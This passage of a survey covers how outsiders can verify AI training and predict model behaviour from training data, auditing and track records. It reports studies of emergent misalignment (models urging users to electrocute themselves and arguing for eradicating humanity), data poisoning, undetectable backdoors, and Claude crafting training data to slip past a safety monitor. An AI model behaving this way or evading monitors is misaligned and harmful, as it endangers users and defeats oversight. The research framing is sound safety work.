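Jia and colleagues proposed a way round this, which they call proof-of-learning. While training the model, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used at each step. If the data is private, the developer publishes only hashes of it, and can't later substitute different data because the hashes wouldn't match.

The verifier first tests whether the starting weights look random. Without this test, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, a developer could train on a private collection first and begin the official record afterwards. For each pass through the data, she then repeats the stretches of training in which the weights moved the most. Rounding errors build up little over a short stretch, so her weights should end up close to the recorded ones. The method adds very little work for the developer, since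 most developers save checkpoints anyway, and the verifier repeats only a fraction of the training.

Because she has to accept weights that are merely close, forged records can pass the test. Later researchers found ways to make such forgeries, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that they take little computation to make. The original experiments also used small models. The larger of the two, ResNet-50, has over 20 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as a 32-billion-weight language model.

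*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added a check based on the fact that neural networks tend to fit a document unusually well for a short while after training on it. If a developer's record lists a document at a certain training step, the weights saved soon afterwards should fit that document unusually well. The check caught every forgery method known from earlier work on proof-of-learning. But the evidence is statistical, and Donaghy and colleagues warn that it could miss a few planted documents, which may be all a dishonest developer needs.

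#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The developer commits to its data and weights, then computes a proof that training on this data produced these weights. Others can check the proof without trusting an auditor or seeing the data or weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called ZkAudit that also lets auditors query the hidden data later. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents came from a particular website and get an answer with a proof.

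These proofs would be ideal if they didn't take so much computation. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step, on 16 images, for a network with 10 million weights. Training a small language model may take 80,000 steps, which at 22 minutes each would take more than three years to prove, and each of those steps involves far more computation than the one in the cited example.

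Researchers have tried to reduce this computation by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) deals only with fine-tuning, which usually needs far less computation than training a model from scratch. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, leave out the training process and prove facts about the finished model, such as its average error on a text that the auditor has chosen. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations that their system covers took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. That is fast enough to be practical, but the auditor learns only how well the hidden model does on her text, not which documents the developer trained it on. In Hays's terms, the proof is about the model's functional capacity, not its origin.

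#### Verifiable training

Srivastava and colleagues return to repeating the training, but remove the rounding differences. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs and rounds the result after each operation. When a number is close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the developer records which way it rounded. An auditor with different chips repeats the training and follows the recorded choices in those cases. If both work honestly, their weights will be identical to the last bit, so the auditor no longer has to accept weights that are only close.

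Both sides also keep hashes of the weights throughout the run. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 80,000 steps, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first step where the hashes differ. A court would then only need someone to repeat that step to find out who was wrong.

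The researchers tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on about a million tokens of Shakespeare. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to follow the developer's rounding only about 20 times per step. A dishonest developer could try to exploit these rounding choices, but could only select among models trained on the agreed data. The public has to trust that at least one of the auditors is honest. The main drawback is that someone has to pay for the training twice.

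OPEN-1B, which the company Gensyn released in September 2026, spreads the work of checking a training run over many people. Donaghy and colleagues wrote software that performs every addition in the same order on every supported type of chip, so they don't need to record rounding choices. They used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, and published the data, a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and see whether the hashes match. Together, volunteers might be able to replay the whole run, which none of them could do alone.

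How much this proves depends on how many steps people check. Each step used several million tokens, enough for thousands of documents. If a developer slipped extra documents into just one step, volunteers who replayed 1,000 different steps chosen at random would have about a 1.2% chance of catching it. They would almost certainly catch a developer that had tampered with one step in a hundred. Since a few planted documents may be enough to change a model's behaviour, volunteers would have to replay nearly the whole run to rule out such tampering. They also depend on Gensyn's proprietary software to do the replay correctly.

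The fixed order made training about five times slower than with standard software on the same machines. This is partly why the model was trained on only a tenth as much text as the comparable Olmo 2 model. Its average score on a set of benchmarks was lower, 25.4 against 31.9. Zingg and colleagues, writing a month later, accept that the method works at this size but consider it too inefficient for the largest models. Those models also go through reinforcement learning, in which the developer trains them on text they generate, so an auditor would have to reproduce that text as well. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a step in this direction, a run with a 1.7-billion-weight model in which the generating and training software gave bit-identical results.

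An auditor of OPEN-1B can be certain which documents went into the model if people have checked every step, but she would still have to work out what the model learned from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore overstate what an audit can show when they say that she can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Documents that someone planted in the published data would also pass the audit, because the developer did train on them.

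#### Attested training

A developer can also train the model inside secure hardware, a protected part of a chip designed to keep even the machine's owner from interfering. The chip hashes the training code as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. The code adds hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. Users can then compare this signed report with the published files without repeating the training.

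Users have to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, and to believe that nobody has broken into the hardware. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one chip. Secure hardware also slows training. So far, developers have used it only to train small models or fine-tune existing ones, though newer chips may remove this limit.

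The public gets the full benefit only if the developer publishes the code, data and weights, since otherwise people have nothing to compare the hashes with. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that hardware records might eventually support narrower claims about secret models, for instance that the developer trained a model to follow a particular set of written principles. Verifying such a claim without exposing the developer's secrets is still an open problem.

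If the developer doesn't keep these records of the training process, nothing can replace them later. A regulator who wants to know how a model was made therefore has to ask the developer, before training starts, to keep them.

### Checking which model a provider runs

Most people use a model by sending questions to a company's servers, and they can't see which model produces the answers. The company might switch to a cheaper model or update the current one without telling them. The same problem arises with open-weight models when users pay someone else to run them.

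Users can check whether a model has changed by periodically repeating a benchmark or a set of questions to which the model gives characteristic answers. A large change in the results suggests that the model has changed, but small differences are hard to detect. If a model should get 80% of 1,000 questions right and a user measures 78%, chance alone could account for the gap, so the user cannot tell whether this is the advertised model or a slightly worse one.

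A customer who doubts that a provider is serving the open-weight model it advertises can run the published weights herself and compare the probabilities of the next word. If her copy gives "house" a probability of 0.20 after "my" and the provider's gives 0.27, the provider has almost certainly changed something, because rounding errors would normally be much smaller. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that such comparisons work better than tests based only on the text of the answers, which tend to miss subtle changes such as the use of a compressed version of the same model. However, many providers don't reveal the probabilities. Closed models also have no published copy to compare with, so outsiders can at most show that the service has changed since they last tested it.

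### Auditors with private access

A developer can also let a few outsiders look at what it won't show to everyone. What they can find out depends on how much access they get. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe several kinds:

- With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read the outputs, like any customer.
- Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probabilities of the next word.
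- White-box access covers the weights and activations, and lets auditors fine-tune the model.
- Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as the training data and code, the documentation and the results of the company's own tests.

Auditors with only black-box access can find only the failures that their questions provoke. A model may behave well on 10,000 test questions and badly on the next one, and its outputs alone give auditors little idea where to look. With white-box access, they can calculate which changes to an input would make a failure more likely, so they can search for failures instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to find out whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it. If they have access to the company's documents and test results, they can see which problems its staff already know about. Casper and colleagues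 conclude that an audit report should state what access the auditors had, since readers can't otherwise judge how much a clean result means.

*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) reports an audit of neural networks that approximate calculations for power grids. With the code alone, the researchers could have tested only an untrained network. Because the developers had also released the weights and the exact procedure for preparing inputs, the researchers could compare trained and untrained versions and see whether training had reduced or worsened certain errors. They suggest that developers of closed models run the same tests themselves and publish signed results. A signature shows that nobody has altered the results since they were signed, but not that the developer ran the tests properly.

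Auditors can have white-box access to a model without receiving a copy of its weights. They can send commands to the company's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises, under a duty of confidentiality like that of financial auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) want to make such audits routine for the leading AI companies. They argue that publication can't settle whether a company's safety claims are true, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

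Giving auditors private access does not remove the difficulties that outsiders have with open models. An auditor may read the training code, approve of the data and test the weights, and still not know whether that code and data produced those weights. Zingg and colleagues point out that parts of such an audit may concern files the developer never used. They worry in particular about government approval, because people tend to trust it even when the inspectors could check very little. Such trust would be unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense. The auditors could ask for one of the proofs of training. Private access has an advantage here, because a company can let an auditor repeat part of the training run using its data and weights without publishing either.

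A user who relies on a private audit has to trust the auditor, who often depends on the company for access and payment. The company also has a say in which questions the auditor asks. A novelist can search a public data set for her own books, but an auditor is unlikely to do it for her. Most users, though, would never examine a published model themselves, and might be better off with a competent inspector who has seen everything. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a country which requires approval for every model could do without publication if it gave its inspectors private access and let them make unannounced checks on the model the company actually serves.

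### What publication costs

The owners of valuable collections, such as specialist journals or company records, are unlikely to license them for a training data set that anyone can copy. A developer that wants to publish its data must therefore either do without this material, which can make the model worse, or keep part of the data closed. Several otherwise open projects have chosen to publish most of their data instead of all of it. Publishing material from human annotators can also raise ethical problems.

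Publishing the weights has a different drawback. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) stresses that a developer can't take a model back if it turns out to cause serious harm. People can remove its safety training cheaply, and a company that no longer runs the model can't filter its answers, limit its use or close the accounts of people who misuse it. Before release, a developer therefore has to judge the model by the worst that others could turn it into.

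The same permanence protects honest users, because nobody else can switch off a model that runs on a hospital's own computers. In 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and similar restrictions could cut off customers abroad at short notice. Researchers have also learned much of what they know about the weaknesses of language models from open-weight ones, and developers of closed models have benefited from this work. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. The case for publishing weights is far stronger for a modest translation model than for one that could help build weapons.

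The danger of irreversible misuse comes mainly from the weights, while the lawsuits and licensing problems come from the data. A developer could in principle publish its data and code, keep the weights private and let auditors confirm that they match. This would answer the novelist's question without giving everyone the model. But when Zingg and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2026, they found no notable model with closed weights and open data.

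## How far the training data predicts the model

If a developer publishes all of a model's training data and proves that nothing else went into it, outsiders can search the data for test questions or a novelist's books. They may also want to know how the model will behave. Researchers can predict the model's average error very well, but their predictions of particular behaviour are much less reliable.

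### Scaling laws

Developers use scaling laws to estimate how good a model will be before they pay to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average error per token on new text, measured by the same negative logarithm that training uses. N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The second term is the error added by having too few weights, and the third is the error added by having too little data. The researchers estimated E as 1.69, A as 406.4, B as 410.7, α as 0.34 and β as 0.28.

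For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937

Doubling the data reduces the last term to 0.134 and the total to 1.908. The probability the model typically gives the right token rises from 14.4% to 14.8%. Besiroglu and colleagues later found mistakes in how Hoffmann's team estimated the constants, but kept the same formula.

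Such formulas work well enough for developers to rely on them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the report also mentions a reasoning task, Hindsight Neglect, on which models had done worse as they got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The formula can't predict particular behaviours, partly because L is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in a million is the number in a drug dose, and the model's probability for the correct number falls from 0.9 to 0.001. The error on that token rises by 6.8, but the average rises by only 0.0000068, which is too little to notice.

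The other reason is that D counts the tokens regardless of their content. The constants depend on the kind of text, but only in a general way. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden behaviour, whether it had 600 million weights or 13 billion. A scaling law would predict practically the same error with or without those documents. Someone would have to read the data to foresee that kind of behaviour.

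### Narrow training with broad effects

Even readers who notice something wrong with the data may not foresee its effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model then wrote insecure code, as someone who had read the examples would expect, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity.

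On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or values, while the original model gave none. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. In another control data set, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model trained on it did not become misaligned either. So a reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful data set from the harmless one.

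Other researchers have since found the effect in many models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets known to cause it. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. They say that most earlier studies used about fifty questions at most, and sometimes fewer than ten, and that the measured rates depend heavily on the questions and on the model that grades the answers. Using 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, they found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. Even a correct forecast of the rate would therefore leave out much of what a user needs to know. However, they trained each model only once on each data set, so some of the differences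 may be due to chance.

The form of the data matters as well as its content. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad medical advice as computer code that returned the same advice, and insecure code as answers to people who wanted advice. The code versions caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%.

Fine-tuning a model on examples of narrow misbehaviour tends to make it misbehave more generally, because the general solution fits the examples with less error and is less sensitive to small disturbances. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, got models to learn only the narrow misbehaviour by penalising changes in their other behaviour. Whether a general solution is easier to reach depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning, and nobody can find that out by reading the fine-tuning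 data.

### Traits in unrelated-looking data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything suspicious, unlike insecure code, which gives a careful reader some warning. They told a model, the "teacher", that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and fine-tuned a second model, the "student", on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

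They repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher and also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. The numbers therefore affect only a model whose weights are arranged like the teacher's, and contain no message about owls that any reader could decode.

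A theorem in the paper explains why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a teacher's weights have moved one small training step away from the starting weights. A student with the same starting weights then takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs at all. Under mild conditions,

(shift in the student's weights) · (shift in the teacher's weights) ≥ 0

The dot is the same entry-by-entry sum of products as in the influence function formula. If this sum is zero or more, the student does not move away from the teacher. Except in special cases, the student also gets a little better at whatever the teacher was trained to do.

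A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its answer to a question about numbers is u + v, and its answer to a question about owls is u. The teacher and the student both start with u and v at 0. Training on owls moves the teacher's u to 1, which also changes its answer about numbers from 0 to 1. The student is then trained to give the teacher's new answer about numbers. Both of the student's weights affect that answer equally, so both move to 0.5. Its answer about owls therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, although its training included no questions about owls. If the student had a different design, in which the answer about owls is u − v, the same training would still move both weights to 0.5, but its answer about owls would stay at 0.

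The theorem covers a single small step in which the student imitates the teacher's outputs exactly. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and in these experiments it used filtered samples of the teacher's text. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how strong the effect will be in practice, and later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two small open-weight models. They found the effect for several animals where the original study had not when they used LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that adds a small correction to the weights, but it vanished when they adjusted all the weights freely. The effect also depended on the standing instructions that come before each conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training,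 but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out, close to the original model's 8.9%.

"Artifact" may be too strong a word. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) saw a trait pass between models when they adjusted all the weights, although in most runs it faded as training continued. Nief and colleagues also could not examine the fine-tuning method behind Cloud's main results, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

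This makes provenance more important, because a reader who knows which model wrote the numbers, and that the student comes from the same starting model, knows that a trait could pass between them. The definition of open data that Zingg and colleagues use requires developers to explain how they generated any synthetic text. This information can reveal the risk, but someone would have to examine the teacher to find out which trait might pass.

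### Screening documents one at a time

Developers usually screen their training data for harmful material with software, often another language model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested how well such screening works against someone trying to evade it. They had Anthropic's model Claude write training examples meant to make a small test model misaligned while getting past a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

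The researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage. A real attacker might not be able to test data against the developer's monitor thousands of times, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often ordinary data gets past a screen and causes harm. It does show that passing a screen is weaker evidence of safety if whoever wrote the data could practise on the same screen. Anyone who published both a data set and the software that had approved it would give attackers this opportunity.

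Clarke and colleagues found a problem that lies in how documents combine, so a better screen would not solve it. In their main experiment, a teacher that always answered in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A student trained on them never answered in German, even when a question mentioned Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without any instruction about German. The student now answered in German to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

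The longer training does not explain this. Students trained for just as many steps on the 5,000 lists alone still never answered in German, and students trained on twenty times as many of the teacher's lists did so at most 4% of the time. Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in all nine settings the researchers tried.

They suggest an explanation that also applies to people. A man who gets a rash every time he eats prawns with peanut sauce might blame the prawns and see no reason to avoid peanuts elsewhere. If he then eats prawns without the sauce a hundred times and gets no rash, he concludes that the peanuts caused it. Similarly, a student that has seen only the teacher's lists connects what it learns about German with lists of numbers, so its ordinary conversations don't change. When the student also sees clean lists, it learns that numbers alone don't go with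 German, so it connects German with the name instead.

The effect also occurs with traits that aren't hidden in numbers. Adding modern bird names to a set of old-fashioned ones raised the rate at which a model answered one particular user like someone from the 19th century from at most 10% to 71.9%. In an experiment with harmful behaviour, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under one specific instruction but stayed at about 4.5% under an ordinary one, so a tester who tried only the ordinary instruction would have found nothing unusual.

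Clarke and colleagues used small models and data designed for the purpose, and they did not test training from scratch. Earlier studies had found that clean data weakens planted behaviour, makes it more specific or leaves it unchanged, so the new effect may be uncommon in practice. Still, it shows that reviewers can't always clear a data set by checking its documents, or even its parts, separately. Someone could download two collections that are each harmless alone, train a model on both and get one that misbehaves. Influence functions have the same problem, because a document's influence can change when other documents are added.

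### Planted behaviour that inspection cannot find

In all these experiments, the researchers could at least discover the behaviour by asking the right question. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some cases no feasible inspection will find such behaviour. They imagine a bank that hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the contractor can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details.

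Their first result applies to any model that sorts inputs into categories. If secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest contractor can build a version that nobody can distinguish from the honest one by sending it inputs, because finding even one input on which the two differ would take an infeasible amount of computation. Their second result is that even inspectors who have the weights and the training data can't tell the two versions apart. It covers two simple kinds of model, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer, and assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems have no efficient solution. Cryptographers widely believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. The second proof doesn't extend to large language models.

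In the second result, the contractor uses the right data and the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure needs, so publishing the data and code would not expose the fraud. Testing whether the starting weights look random, as in proof-of-learning, would not expose it either, because no efficient test can tell the contractor's numbers from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together.

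The situation is somewhat better if a dishonest developer can tamper only with the data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers planted behaviour that the model learns only from examples showing which inputs should trigger it. If training on these examples teaches the model the rule for which inputs trigger the behaviour, a defender with as many examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. A rule that is easy to plant this way therefore cannot be impossible for others to work out. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the behaviour, and someone who has them already knows that something is wrong. Kaneko's result does not show how to discover this in the first place.

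### Reading the data through the model

The results on narrow training and number lists suggest that the effect of a data set depends on the model that learns from it. One way to account for this is to run the data through that model before training and see how it responds, as Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) did in *Persona Vectors*.

Researchers begin with a trait such as flattery. They instruct the model to flatter in one set of conversations and to be frank in another, and record its activations while it answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the persona vector is the difference between the two sets' average activations. Suppose the model had only two activations, averaging 3 and 5 when it flatters and 0 and 1 when it is frank. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

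They then compare each answer in the training data with the answer that the model itself would have given to the same question:

score = average of [(activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer) · v]

If the activations average (2, 3) for the training answers and (1, 1) for the model's own answers, the difference is (1, 2) and the score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A high score means that the training answers are more flattering than the model's own, as the model represents flattery. Subtracting the activations for its own answers matters because some questions invite flattery from any model, and training a model on answers it would have given anyway should change it little.

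The researchers calculated such scores for three traits (malice, flattery and making things up) in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models on data sets of varying quality. The scores correlated strongly with how much of each trait the models showed afterwards. In collections of real conversations, the method also found examples that shifted a model's personality even though another language model had classified them as harmless. Some of the examples linked to making things up were answers to questions too vague to answer properly.

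*Persona Vectors* gives good evidence that the effects of training data are easier to predict when people examine the data together with the model's internals. But someone has to choose the traits beforehand, so the method can miss a change that nobody thought to look for. It also requires the model's weights and its answer to every question in the data set. Generating those answers takes a lot of computation when the data set is large.

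*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used the published checkpoints of an Olmo 3 model and found that these vectors form early in training. Vectors from early checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the finished model, which suggests that they are stable enough to measure in advance. However, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard procedure finds no usable vector, although a vector from a related model works. Failing to find a vector therefore does not show that the model lacks the trait.

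Li and colleagues doubt that emergent misalignment is a change of persona. In an Olmo model, the direction linked to misalignment from bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one from insecure code. When they tried to correct the model trained on bad medical advice using the insecure-code direction, it became more misaligned.

They propose a simpler measure, the similarity between a user's question and the training data in the original model's activations. They averaged the activations over the training questions and measured the distance from this average to each of 822 other questions. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, fine-tuned models gave worse answers to questions closer to the training data. The correlation between distance and misalignment averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that misalignment always falls with distance. It was close to zero for the models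 before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could help predict which questions a model would answer badly afterwards.

These correlations probably make the method look more accurate than it would be for a single question. Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation from the part of each network where it was strongest. Their measure predicts where misalignment will appear if the data causes it, which is only part of what a developer wants to know before training.

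### How good the forecasts are

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict the size of the change. They averaged the model's activations over the training data, added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered test questions, and took the resulting behaviour as their forecast. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. The researchers tried to promote four favourites, each with data that never mentioned it. The table shows how often a model with 14 billion weights named each one.

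| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third gets the direction right but misses most of the change, and the fourth is completely wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples and reported the best result, which a real forecaster could not do. They did not test mixtures of biased and ordinary data, where Clarke's results suggest forecasting would be hardest.

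The largest test so far does not use activations, and was run by a different team from the one behind persona vectors. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues compiled more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set would significantly increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. Leading language models did badly when they simply read a sample of the data and made a forecast. Given one case where the misbehaviour increased and one where it didn't, even the best model gave the first a higher probability only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

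The researchers did better by dividing up the task. A language model searched the data set and rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with how common each kind of misbehaviour had been in earlier experiments and how prone the model being studied already was to it. This raised the figure to 80% for models and data sets not used to fit the formula. So reading the data can be informative without access to activations, if the reader also has results from many earlier training runs.

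The system is less reliable than the 80% figure suggests. It classified about 70% of cases correctly on a test with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, but only about 22% of cases in the original set turned out badly. If it is right 70% of the time for each outcome, out of 100 data sets it would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 78. Most of its warnings would be false alarms, and it would miss about seven harmful data sets. That may be good enough to decide which data to examine more closely, but not to declare a data set safe. The test also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and when the researchers used the forecasts to clean up a data set, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

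Nearly all of this research is about fine-tuning, often on only a few thousand examples. Nobody has shown that similar methods can forecast the behaviour of a model trained from scratch on trillions of tokens. In that case, there is no trained model to run the data through beforehand.

Open data and open weights together have already been useful for understanding fine-tuning. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studied Dolci, a collection of training data that Ai2 published with Olmo 3. Part of it is pairs of answers, with the better one marked, so that a model can learn which kind people prefer. The researchers used a model's internal activity to identify how the preferred answers differed from the rejected ones. They found that training on these pairs makes a model easier to talk out of its safety rules, which its makers presumably did not intend. With the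 data alone, the researchers would have had to guess which of these differences a model would learn.

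## Predicting a model's successes and failures from its record

The forecasts in the previous section used a model's training data, its activations or both. Someone who has neither can still ask the model thousands of questions, grade the answers and look for a pattern in the mistakes. If the pattern were clear enough, users would know when to rely on the next answer, and some researchers think that is all trust requires.

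### When mistakes are predictable

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out this approach in detail. It is enough to predict an answer's validity, which means whether it will be correct, safe or whatever else the user requires. Nobody has to predict the exact words, since people often use a model because they couldn't have written the answer themselves. A validity predictor is a separate model that forecasts validity, and it can be far simpler than the system that produces the answers.

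The paper measures unpredictability, Q, by how badly the best available predictor does. For a fixed model that treats each question independently of earlier ones, the definition is

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)], taking the minimum over all predictors p̂ in F_b

Here i is the question, s the system and u the user. V is the validity to be predicted, and v is the outcome, 1 if the answer is valid and 0 if not. The predictor p̂ gives a probability that the answer will be valid, and S is the penalty for prediction error. E is the average over the questions that people ask. F_b is the set of predictors that someone could build with a budget b of data, computing power and other resources. S is often the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If a predictor gives an answer a 0.9 chance of being valid, the penalty is 0.01 if the answer is valid and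 0.81 if it isn't.

Suppose a pharmacist is choosing between two models that each answer 70% of her questions correctly. Model A fails whenever a question involves converting units, and never otherwise. Model B makes its mistakes at random. A predictor for A can give every question with a conversion a probability of 0 and every other question a probability of 1, for a loss of 0. The best predictor for B has to give every question a probability of 0.7, so its loss is

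0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

More computing power would not help predict B's mistakes, because nothing about the questions separates the ones it gets right from the ones it gets wrong. The two models would tie on a leaderboard, but the pharmacist has to check everything B tells her. She can rely on A if she does the conversions herself.

The paper uses "validity envelope" for the cases in which a system can be relied on, defined as the largest set of cases in which the average validity is at least some level ω and the predictor's loss is at most some level σ. If the pharmacist requires ω = 0.99 and σ = 0.01, A's envelope contains all the questions without a conversion, which make up 70% of the total, while B's envelope is empty.

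Unpredictability depends on who is predicting. A user who can't tell which questions involve a conversion is no better off with A than with B, and mistakes that look random now may show a pattern once someone builds a better predictor. A low Q alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that is always wrong is perfectly predictable. People may have to choose between accuracy and predictability. In one contest for AI agents, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than the entry Juohmaru, but its failures were much harder to predict.

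A system that is easy to understand can still make mistakes that are hard to predict. For example, anyone can understand a spam filter that lets every email through, but to predict its mistakes they would have to do the filter's job themselves and work out which emails are spam.

The paper describes an early test of such a predictor on four versions of GPT-3, which had to reformat messy data. The largest version got about 69% of the tasks right, so a predictor that knew only this average would have had a loss of about 0.21, as for model B. A small predictor that used features of the task and the model reduced this to 0.125. Using GPT-3's own confidence in its answers gave a lower loss, 0.096, but this required running GPT-3 first. Further training on human preferences has also made some models' confidence a worse guide to whether they are right.

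The researchers then skipped every task that the predictor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures, lost only 1.5% of the correct answers, and raised the share of correct answers from 55.2% to 69.2%. Skipping such tasks would save a company money, but nearly a third of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

### Rating what each question demands

A predictor trained on one kind of task may be useless for another. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by describing all questions in the same terms. They wrote 18 scales for rating a question's demands, each running from 0 to "5 or more". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person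 would need to answer it. They also recorded the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on. The researchers gave all the questions to 15 models and measured how each model's success fell as the demands rose. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, excluding questions that demand more of another ability. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Adding hundreds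 of harder questions to the test would lower the model's average mark but should hardly change its ability score.

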